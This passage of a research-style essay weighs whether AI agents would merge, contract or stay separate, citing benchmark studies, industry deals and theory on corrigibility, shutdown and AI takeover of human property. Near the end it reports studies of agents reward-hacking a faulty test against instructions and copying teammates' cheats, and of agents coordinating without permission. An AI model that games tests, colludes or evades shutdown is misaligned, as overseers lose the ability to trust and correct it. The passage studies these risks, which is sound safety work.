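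*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports results from 14 combinations of models and tests, originally published by Choi and colleagues. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A majority vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern across nine studies. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than alternatives that used repeated sampling or matched resources, and they scored no higher in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average probably understates what teams can do.

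*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. An agent bases its messages on what it knows, so a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the agent already had. A single agent that has all the information and uses it perfectly must therefore do at least as well as a team that passes messages. Tran and Kiela tested this with four models on questions that require combining several facts, and limited how much text the single agent and the team could each generate while reasoning. The single agent did best or was statistically tied for best at every limit except the lowest, which left almost no room for reasoning.

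The argument assumes that a single agent can use all the relevant information well and has access to it, and both assumptions can fail. Models use long inputs imperfectly, so a team of agents that divides or filters the material may do better than one overloaded agent. Separate companies also keep some information private, so there may be no single agent that has all of it.

A small experiment in *PACE* tested the second case. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After a discussion, the five agents did so 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

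This resembles the choice between a successor with both companies' records and two agents that summarise their records for each other. The gap would probably be smaller with current models, since Llama 3.1 8B is old and small. The warehouse and delivery agents could also close the gap without merging, by agreeing to exchange complete records for the night shift instead of summaries, if their owners were willing.

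### Tasks that suit a team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools and computing budget. Teams did best in financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a problem separately. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on that task. On web research, a team without a central coordinator scored 9.2% higher than a single agent.

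In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Team members had to divide a limited budget and use part of it to keep one another informed. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already got right more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in the results.

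In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents and a single agent performed almost equally well on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, well within chance. When the team could use two to three times as much computing power, the two tied at 73.9%.

Building a whole program is a harder test because it takes hours and the parts have to fit together. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate work to up to 20 others, giving both the same tasks. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. With equal budgets, the single agent did as well or better.

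The team's advantage was larger on hard tasks, but part of it came from more thorough checking. On a task to rebuild a database tool, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. A single agent told to study the original tool's behaviour first, and to check its work against it, reached 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and a team added only 2 points. This suggests better models may need less help from teams, at least on tasks of this size.

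On very long jobs, however, teams may outperform single agents. Lyu and colleagues let both work on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. The teams overtook the single agents late in the run, even at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. A single agent with a long history tended to keep making small changes to the same code. Restarting it with an empty conversation led to faster early progress on all three tasks, which fits Tran and Kiela's point about overloaded agents.

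Teams can also save money by using expensive models only in the roles that need them. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), Samway and D'souza report that coding teams outperformed single agents but cost three to seven times as much. A team with a strong lead agent and cheap planners kept 47.5% of the improvement from an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. Using cheap models to write the code made the result worse.

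Teams of agents have done best on tasks where software can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 agents running on Qwen3.8-27B 12 hours to work on tasks such as speeding up computer code or writing formal proofs. Only the best solution counted. Ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of 12 tasks. The researchers also tried one team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten smaller teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%.

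Their explanation compares the average quality of an attempt with the number of attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts is expected to score about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

when *N* is large. Agents in a team share discoveries, which raises *μ*. On one machine-learning task, separate agents averaged 52.1 and teams of ten averaged 79.0. But a team counts as one attempt, so a single team of 100 gets no benefit from variation between attempts. Larger teams also stopped improving. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

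If 100 agents merged, their owner could run them as ten independent teams instead of one large team and keep the best result. Since the agents would share a goal, none would object if another team's solution won. These experiments are therefore evidence for variety and some independence within a system, which common ownership allows. Separate companies would also explore different approaches, but a company with a worse solution would have to buy or copy the better one.

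The warehouse and delivery companies have the strongest case for a single planner when the crew, docks and routes have to fit together and one agent can keep track of them all. If most of the work can be divided, as in financial analysis, several agents may do it better, and a contract may be enough to combine their results.

### The choice nobody has tested

In all these experiments, people assigned the agents' goals and decided which partnerships were possible. Agents in the coalition study could join a group, but each kept its own model and could leave in the next round. The coding agents worked for a main agent from the start, so they had no independent control to give up. No published experiment appears to have offered language-model agents a real choice between staying separate, signing a contract and handing everything to a common successor.

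Researchers could add the option of merging to an existing game. For example, Wyse and colleagues used a grid game to compare contracts with promises. A new version could let the players give all their chips to a third agent instructed to maximise a weighted average of their scores. The researchers could then vary how reliable the contracts were, whether the players could inspect the third agent's instructions, and whether they could secretly keep some chips. If the theory applies to these agents, they should merge more often when contracts are unreliable and inspection is easy.

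Such a test would show whether agents recognise an incentive to merge when a prompt gives them one. It would reveal less about agents with lasting goals and resources of their own, because a player told to maximise its score for one game has little to lose by handing over control. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with different wording, since describing the third agent as a teammate might produce more mergers than describing it as a replacement.

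## Evidence from companies and deployed AI systems

Companies often choose between merging, contracting and competing, and some of them now build or use AI agents. But people have made these choices, so the choices are mostly evidence of what owners have reason to do. They are evidence about the agents only where a system's own objective affected the outcome.

### Computers and the size of firms

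In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops through a computer system at headquarters. The system used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when each shop mixed dough, what it baked, whether it called in extra staff and when it gave out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as an early example of headquarters taking over local decisions.

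In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating orders for each store and sharing live sales data with suppliers. The same technology centralised decisions within Walmart and helped it coordinate with suppliers that stayed independent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also collect figures on the American economy as a whole.

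| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest retailers' share of the market | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (2025) |
| Share of retail spending at retailers with fewer than 100 employees | over 50% (1982) | about 25% (2017) |
| Takeovers that add to a company a private-equity firm already owns, as a share of its buyouts | 43% (2002) | almost 72% (2020) |
| Ten largest companies' share of stock-market value | about 19% (2010) | about 38% (2025) |

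Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, and large software investments tend to come before gains in market share.

This fits the prediction that better computing favours larger firms, but does not prove it. A company that plans to expand may buy software first, and a successful company can afford more of it. Cheaper transport, easier finance or weaker merger control could also have helped large firms over the same decades. Most of the rise in retail came before modern AI.

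National concentration figures can also mislead, because they can rise while the number of competitors in each town stays the same. Suppose ten towns each have two independent shops of equal size. Each of the twenty owners has 5% of national sales, so the top four have 20%. If a chain buys one shop in every town, it has 50%, and the top four have 65%, but each town still has two competing shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a study that attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new areas.

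A firm's sales are also a poor measure of how much it does itself. The firms that invested heavily in technology grew mainly in sales, not in staff. A retailer that doubles its sales with the same workforce may have grown internally by automating its warehouses, or it may have made more use of the market by hiring outside companies to run them.

Other evidence points towards decentralisation. Klein and Wieczorek cite earlier work by Brynjolfsson and Hitt which found that information technology drove decentralisation. They also note that online platforms for temporary work made it cheaper to find outside workers but did not replace the firm. A plausible reason is that people still had to specify the work, monitor it and settle disputes. If AI agents take over those tasks, outsourcing could grow much more than it did with those platforms.

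There is little direct evidence on AI. In 2025 Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future work whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. These questions can't be answered from adoption figures alone, because a company can use AI to manage more work in-house or to buy more from others. A good test would measure how much work each company buys from others before and after adopting AI, and compare the change with that at similar companies that got AI later for reasons unrelated to their growth.

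### Windsurf loses its supplier

Some companies that make AI agents build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while others, such as Harvey and Sierra, adapt models made by other companies. Shahidi and colleagues draw this distinction, which is the AI industry's version of the choice between making and buying. Training a model has a high fixed cost, while most of the cost of running an agent rises with use. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent makers will end up building their own models. If agent makers have to do so, their market will probably become as concentrated as the market for models already is.

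A company that depends on another's models can have its access to them reduced. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported that Anthropic had significantly reduced its direct access to two Claude models. According to The American Bazaar (2025), Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 when that model launched, although the rival tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion, but Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent.

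Windsurf was vulnerable to hold-up because it had built its product around models it did not control. A supplier that uses hold-up normally wants to keep selling on better terms, but Anthropic gave a different reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which explains why Anthropic had to turn some customers away, but not why it chose Windsurf.

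Competition between model developers explains the choice better. Anthropic apparently kept supplying other tools that competed with its own coding agent, Claude Code. Windsurf differed from those tools because OpenAI was planning to buy it. After that purchase fell through in July 2025, Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude.

The case also shows that a company can lose contracts with other firms by merging, a loss that a comparison of the two partners leaves out. Windsurf lost a contract before any merger had taken place. Suppose the delivery company could save $100 a day by merging with a retailer, but a rival retailer would then cancel a contract worth $120 a day to the delivery company. The merger would leave the combined company $20 a day worse off.

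### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor was in a similar position. The analyst firm IDC (2026) observed in June that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models to Cursor while competing with it through their own coding agents. This gave them influence over Cursor's costs and the timing of its releases. When customers used Cursor more, much of the extra revenue went to expensive outside models.

Cursor had already begun to train its own models, called Composer. In April 2026 it agreed to train models with SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. Under the agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition*, 2026). SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

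Cursor explained the purchase by its need for more computing power. In April it wrote that it wanted to take its model training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". After the purchase, Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's computers would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

The need for large-scale computing power explains why Cursor needed a partner, but not why it needed to be bought, because companies can rent computing power. The April agreement already gave Cursor access to xAI's data centre. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early July the two companies were preparing to launch their first jointly developed model. They released it that month as Grok 4.5, before the purchase was complete.

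The terms of the April agreement fit the theory of hold-up better. The agreement fixed the price in advance, which protected SpaceX if Cursor wanted more once SpaceX had used its computing power to improve Cursor's models. Walking away would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, which gave it a reason to stay after Cursor had shared what it knew about coding agents. Neither company said the terms were meant to prevent hold-up. If they were, the contract already provided much of the protection that theorists expect from a merger.

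The $10 billion payment also made the purchase look cheaper. SpaceX would owe it only if it did not buy Cursor, so buying cost $50 billion more than declining. Cursor was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation above $50 billion, so SpaceX might have had reason to buy even if common ownership added little to Cursor's value. Because SpaceX paid in shares, the real cost also depended on their value.

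Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. It also withheld Astra, its next model. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

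OpenAI did not ask for more money, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, so this was not hold-up in the usual sense either. Its stated reason resembles the mechanism in the reputation models, in which a firm that breaks one contract finds the next one harder to get. But OpenAI also had other motives, since SpaceX is a direct competitor and Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026). Distrust and rivalry could each explain the refusal to supply, so the refusal alone does not show which mattered more.

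Losing OpenAI's models may have been manageable for Cursor because it had several suppliers. Its founder, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to Simplify. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that usage is not a good measure of revenue or value. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over a reported sale to OpenAI, but it increased the computing power available for Claude on Cursor, which another competitor had just bought. Rivalry between developers therefore does not always lead them to refuse supply.

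Customers have limited protection from such decisions. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching cloud services help customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider drops them. A company can protect itself with a second supplier or a longer notice period, and both cost far less than a merger.

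### Agents that stay separate

Most deployed agents remain separate and connect through protocols. A2A carries messages between agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The warehouse company could put its booking system behind an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions and the information each one needs. The delivery agent would read the list, choose "reserve a dock", and send a time and a lorry number. The server would make the booking and return a confirmation. Any other agent that supports MCP could use the same server.

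Shared formats make partners easier to replace, which reduces one reason to merge. But support for a protocol does not mean companies use it widely, as Rijo's low count of A2A users suggests.

Klein and Wieczorek describe problems with earlier attempts to connect business software. Companies split large programs into services that called one another through fixed interfaces, but the interfaces kept changing, and one service's failure could spread to others. Two services could also use the same field name for different things. For example, "ready at six" might mean packed in one system and loaded in another. The companies often ended up using a central platform to manage identities and records. Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to do better because they can translate between formats without rigid rules, but a model may also get the meaning wrong.

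A common protocol also leaves a lot of power with the company whose agent deals with the user. Hydari and Muzaffar give two examples from OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI let outside firms, such as Wolfram, offer plugins inside ChatGPT, and later withdrew the feature. In 2025, it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee. In later guidance, OpenAI recommended that developers send most buyers to an outside checkout, and it limited purchases inside ChatGPT to selected partners and tests. A firm that had built its product around either feature would have had to change the product and could not have vetoed OpenAI's decision.

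Hadfield and Koh review simulated markets in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. In such cases, separate agents can achieve part of what a merger between competitors would, without an agreement or a common owner.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $130 on the first day, but the other then matches the cut and both earn $60 a day for the rest of the week. The first station to cut averages $70 a day over the week, so a learning algorithm may come to avoid price cuts. Some researchers think collusion arises because algorithms stop trying new prices too early, and that forcing them to try more would lower prices.

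Pricing algorithms that coordinate with each other are the closest observed case to agents combining on their own, because each algorithm pursues its own profit and nobody has to tell it to cooperate. But they coordinate only on prices. They do not share costs or plans, and either owner can replace its algorithm at any time. Where such coordination works, customers pay more and owners have less reason to pay for a merger.

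### Averaging weights

Engineers can combine some models that share the same structure by averaging the weights at each position. Suppose a model has two weights, 1.0 and 0.5, and engineers train two copies of it. Training on dock schedules raises the first weight to 1.2 in one copy, and training on lorry routes raises the second to 0.8 in the other. The averaged model has weights of 1.1 and 0.65, so it keeps half of each change. Engineers could also add both changes in full to the original weights, which gives 1.2 and 0.8. Neither method is certain to preserve both skills, because the changes may interfere with each other.

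Averaging generally fails for models trained separately from different starting points. A tiny network shows why. Suppose *x* is how many minutes late a lorry is, with a negative number if it is early, and the network has to calculate how far the lorry is from its schedule. It can do this with two units:

max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

The first unit measures lateness and the second measures earliness. A second network might have learned the same thing with the units in the opposite order. The weights on *x* are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second. Both networks are always right, but averaging these weights gives 0 and 0, so the combined network's output is "exactly on time" for every lorry.

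Swapping the units in one network first would solve the problem here. But ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and large models have thousands of units in each layer. Algorithms can search for a good match, but separately trained models may have learned different features, in which case some units will have no counterpart. Models with different numbers of layers do not have weights in corresponding positions. Copies of the same model avoid most of these problems because their units start in the same order and further training usually changes them only slightly.

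Two companies that adapted the same downloadable model could merge their versions by averaging the weights, if both were willing to share them. This usually would not work for agents that OpenAI and Anthropic built independently.

### Distillation

Distillation works between models with different structures because it copies behaviour instead of weights. Engineers give the original model, called the teacher, many tasks and record its answers. They then train another model, the student, to produce similar answers. Each task provides more information if they can also see the teacher's probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives one loading dock a 70% chance of being best, a second 25% and a third 5%, the student can learn how the alternatives compare as well as which dock ranks first.

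The warehouse and delivery companies could also use both agents as teachers and train a successor, the student, on a mixture of their answers. But a student that learned an equal mixture perfectly would average the teachers' probabilities. This is linear pooling, which Lee and colleagues proved cannot benefit both agents. The companies could instead train the student on a logarithmic combination of the two sets of probabilities. Either way, the student would learn how the teachers behaved on the training tasks, which might not show what they would do in new situations.

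A developer can distill another company's model without that company's consent if it can collect enough of the model's answers. According to Simplify, OpenAI has alleged that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. In such a case, the original model keeps running and its owner faces a stronger competitor, so distillation can spread abilities without reducing the number of separate systems.

An agent that passes work to specialist services could collect their answers in the same way. Major providers' business terms exclude customer data from training by default, but Hydari and Muzaffar note that outsiders can't easily check where observation ends and training begins. Even without training on the answers, the agent's owner can see which services people use, where those services fail and which results users accept. Specialists that fear this may have reason to keep their work in-house or sell the whole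 business.

### Routing and orchestration

Routing sends each request to one of several models and leaves the models unchanged. In orchestration, one agent divides a job, gives the parts to other models or tools, and assembles the results. A coding tool that offers models from several suppliers can use either method, and none of the suppliers has to share its weights.

Suppose the warehouse agent answers 90% of scheduling questions correctly but only 60% of routing questions, and the delivery agent does the reverse. If half the questions are of each kind, either agent alone gets 75% right. A system that always sent questions to the better agent would get 90% right, and one that sent a tenth of them to the wrong agent would get 87%. Most of the gain from combining the two agents' skills would be available without merging them.

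This arrangement is also easy to reverse. A supplier can withdraw its model, as OpenAI decided to do with Cursor, and the operator can replace any model that becomes too expensive. But the suppliers' models do not come to share a goal. The orchestrator has to turn the user's instructions into separate tasks, and a supplier's model may still serve its developer better than it serves the user.

### How far integration has gone

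Companies have used every degree of integration short of a full merger of independent agents.

| Degree of integration | Observed case | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | Agents that use MCP or A2A | Developers and users |
| Contract | OpenAI's supply of models to Cursor | The two companies |
| Common owner | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor | The companies' owners |
| Common goal | Coding agents that work as a team for one user | The system's operator |
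| Common successor | Only partial cases, such as Grok 4.5 and averaged copies of one model | Developers |

Two developers built Grok 4.5 together, but it was not a successor in Dai's sense, because no two independent agents negotiated its goal or handed over resources to it. Cursor's website also continued to list its Composer models beside Grok after the purchase. Averaged models are technically closer to a successor, since one set of weights combines two, but the originals can keep running and their owners can delete the result.

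There is no documented case of separately owned agents choosing to replace themselves with a common successor. This is weak evidence about whether they would have an incentive to, because their owners have not given them the authority to do so. An early case would probably involve human decisions. For example, the warehouse and delivery companies might stay independent but commission one agent to serve both, agree on how it should weigh their interests, and shut down their existing agents.

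## What integration would do to human oversight

A corrigible AI system lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. Most owners today expect to have this power over their agents. An AI system looking for a merger partner would have to consider who has this power over the other system, because those people may want the same power over the successor.

### Corrigible agents as merger partners

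Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI, meaning one that people can shut down or change, seemingly could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible. The same problem arises if both are corrigible in different ways, for example because they answer to different people. Dai expected the ability to merge to be important to an AI's competitiveness. If so, keeping an AI corrigible puts it at a disadvantage, which made Dai pessimistic about some approaches to AI safety.

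Either system may have a reason to refuse to integrate. If the one without overseers would get 100 alone and 120 from the successor, as in the earlier example, it can accept at most a one-in-six chance that the other system's overseers will shut the successor down or give it a useless goal. The corrigible system may be unable to accept a successor without overseers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists "corrigible progeny" as a requirement for corrigibility, which means that any system the agent builds must be corrigible too.

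How much this disadvantages a corrigible system depends on what the other systems are like. If nine AIs out of ten are corrigible in compatible ways, each of the nine has eight possible partners and the tenth has none. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), similarly expects that if most AIs share roughly human values, they will band together against the few that do not.

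Corrigible agents can also use contracts. If the delivery company switches off its agent, the company still owes the warehouse company for the pallets. Where courts work and contracts are cheap, a corrigible agent loses little by being a poor merger partner. Dai's argument is strongest for dealings between systems so powerful that no court could hold them to a contract.

A partner might more readily accept a narrower shutdown power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. A partner might agree to a shutdown if inspectors find a danger to the public, but not if an owner wants a better price. If this limit cut the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 5%, the partner would value the successor at 114 instead of 96 and would agree to merge. However, a short list of circumstances could leave people unable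 to stop the system when an unforeseen reason to do so arises.

### Two sets of overseers

The overseers of both original systems could oversee the merged one. The warehouse and delivery companies might each keep a switch that stops the shared system, or stopping it might require both to agree. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of stopping the system needlessly in a given year and a 20% chance of failing to stop it in an emergency, and their mistakes are independent.

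| Who can stop the system | Chance of a needless shutdown | Chance that nobody stops it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 5% | 20% |
| Either company | 9.75% | 4% |
| Only both together | 0.25% | 36% |

Letting either company stop the system is safest for the public, but it also allows hold-up. The warehouse company could threaten to shut the system down in the busiest week of the year unless the delivery company paid more. The power to change the system's goal is even harder to share. If either company could change the goal alone, each could redirect the system to its own benefit, so both would probably insist on joint consent.

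*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats such conflicts as both a governance and an engineering problem, because someone has to decide whose interests come first. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. The founders would therefore have to decide who counts as a legitimate overseer, including after one of the companies gets a new owner.

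Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that laws in finance, health, transport and criminal justice may continue to require human oversight. A law could also require every successor to keep the shutdown controls of the systems it replaces, much as a company formed by a merger normally takes on the debts of both. Where that law applied, it would reverse the disadvantage that worried Dai, because a system that refused human control could not legally merge with another. But a country might decline to pass the law so that its own developers had an advantage.

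### When an agent would choose to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) showed that an agent can have an incentive to keep its off switch if its goal is to satisfy its overseer's preferences but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose the delivery agent has a new route plan with a 60% chance of gaining $100 and a 40% chance of losing $80. If the agent acts at once, the expected gain is $28. If it waits for a manager who always recognises a bad plan, the expected gain is $60, because the manager will stop the plan if it would lose money.

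Real managers make mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent whose beliefs about a plan's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. It should wait for approval only if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*),

where *β* measures how error-prone the manager is. If *σ* is $10 and *β* is $5, the limit is $10, so an agent that expects to gain $8 will wait.

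Merging could make an agent less willing to wait. If two such agents pool independent evidence of equal quality, *σ*² halves and the limit falls to $5, so a successor that still expects to gain $8 will act without asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that an agent has less reason to keep its off switch if it can get the same information elsewhere, and that it may not defer at all if it starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality.

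But separate agents can push each other into acting too soon. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The table shows what the first system gets in each case, and the second system is in the same position.

| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| First system waits for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
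| First system shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second system shuts down, the first does best by waiting, so each system is corrigible on its own. If the second acts, the first does better by acting too. With these numbers, a system should stop waiting once it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Both may therefore act and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each by waiting. A single system that served both countries equally would wait. An agreement to wait might achieve the same result if each country could check that the other was keeping it.

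### Hanson's case for law

Hanson hoped that law would protect people even from AI systems that did not share their values. His 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with people, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

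*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replied that an AI that wanted people to have what they value would in principle be far better than one that only traded with them. Hanson's proposal is more attractive as a fallback in case developers cannot reliably give AI systems such values.

Dai objected that AIs with merged utility functions would not need laws among themselves, because they would have no conflicts for a court to settle. If AIs can merge easily, Dai argued, working to preserve human legal institutions for their sake would probably be futile.

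*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks when powerful AIs would gain by taking what people own. At first glance, they would gain if the property was worth more to them, after subtracting the resources spent taking it, than anything its owner might produce with it. The post's author had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are, but later became somewhat more hopeful.

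One reason for hope is that AIs might fear the precedent set by taking people's property. Suppose ten AIs of unequral strength agreed that anyone could take property from those too weak to resist. People would lose theirs first, but the weakest AI might be next, so it would have a reason to defend everyone's property. After it, the next weakest would be in the same position. If all ten merged, none would have this reason. If they merged into two blocs, they would still need rules between them, but could agree on rules that did not protect people.

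### The share people could keep

In the core, no player can get more than the grand coalition's value minus what the others could produce without that player, which limits how much people could keep. The table treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another, and assumes that together they can produce a value of 100. The table is only an illustration, because nobody can measure these amounts and people rarely act as a single player.

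| | AI systems' output without people | People's output without AI systems | People's share in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems need human work | 60 | 10 | 10 to 40 |
| AI systems need little human work | 88 | 10 | 10 to 12 |
| AI systems can seize everything at a cost of 15 | 85 | 0 | 0 to 15 |
| AI systems can seize everything at no cost | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AI systems need people's legal consent | 0 | 10 | 10 to 100 |

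People get nothing if AI systems lose nothing by excluding them. In the third row, the most people can get equals what AI systems would lose by seizing their property, so a law that increases this loss helps even if it can't make seizure impossible. In the last row, AI systems can produce nothing without people's consent, perhaps because only people can own land and power stations. The core then allows people a very large share. But the zero in that row depends on someone enforcing the law, and AI systems that controlled the courts and the police could ignore it.

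A merger between AI systems could weaken people's bargaining position even if their consent remained essential. Suppose that, with people's consent, either of two AI systems could produce 70 and both together could produce 100. Neither people nor AI systems could produce anything without the other. Before a merger, neither AI can get more than 30, because people could leave it out and produce 70 with the other AI, so people get at least 40 of the 100. If the two AIs merge, people have no alternative partner, and the core allows any division of the 100, including one that gives people nothing. People's Shapley value falls from about 57 to 50.

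Millidge expects a merged mind's values to come from the minds that form it, since an AI that doesn't care about paperclips would not join a mind devoted to them. This would help people only if they were members, or if enough members cared about them. One reader of the transcript saw no good reason to be confident that AI coalitions would include people. Millidge suggests that people might take part through brain-computer interfaces, but admits to having no good answers yet.

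### Overseeing one system or many

Merging also changes what overseers have to inspect. With ten separate agents, they have to inspect each one and consider 45 pairs that might influence each other. After a merger, they have only one system to inspect, although that inspection may be much harder.

However, one fault in a single system could affect everything it controls. Suppose ten systems each run a tenth of a country's freight, and each has an independent 2% chance of a disastrous hidden fault. There is an 18% chance that at least one will fail, but almost no chance that all ten will. A single system with the same fault rate has a 2% chance of stopping all freight at once. The average loss is the same, but a country can recover more easily when nine tenths of its freight is still moving.

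With many agents, it can be hard to find out who is responsible for harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult agents from other makers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others insist they did nothing wrong. If one system had done all the work and kept a record of it, investigators would at least know where to look.

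Separate systems protect against a general failure only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), argues that one feature of a shared environment could make many copies of a model misbehave at once. In recent incidents, agents meant to work separately coordinated without permission. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another model family. If developers merge, overseers may have fewer families to choose from.

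### How cheating spread between separate agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how easily bad behaviour passes from one agent to another. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests for each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to pass particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test.

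Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of them cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

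Other models behaved differently. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 86% cheated when the record contained one accepted cheat, compared with 9% when it contained none. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows agents a method that works. The second effect would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

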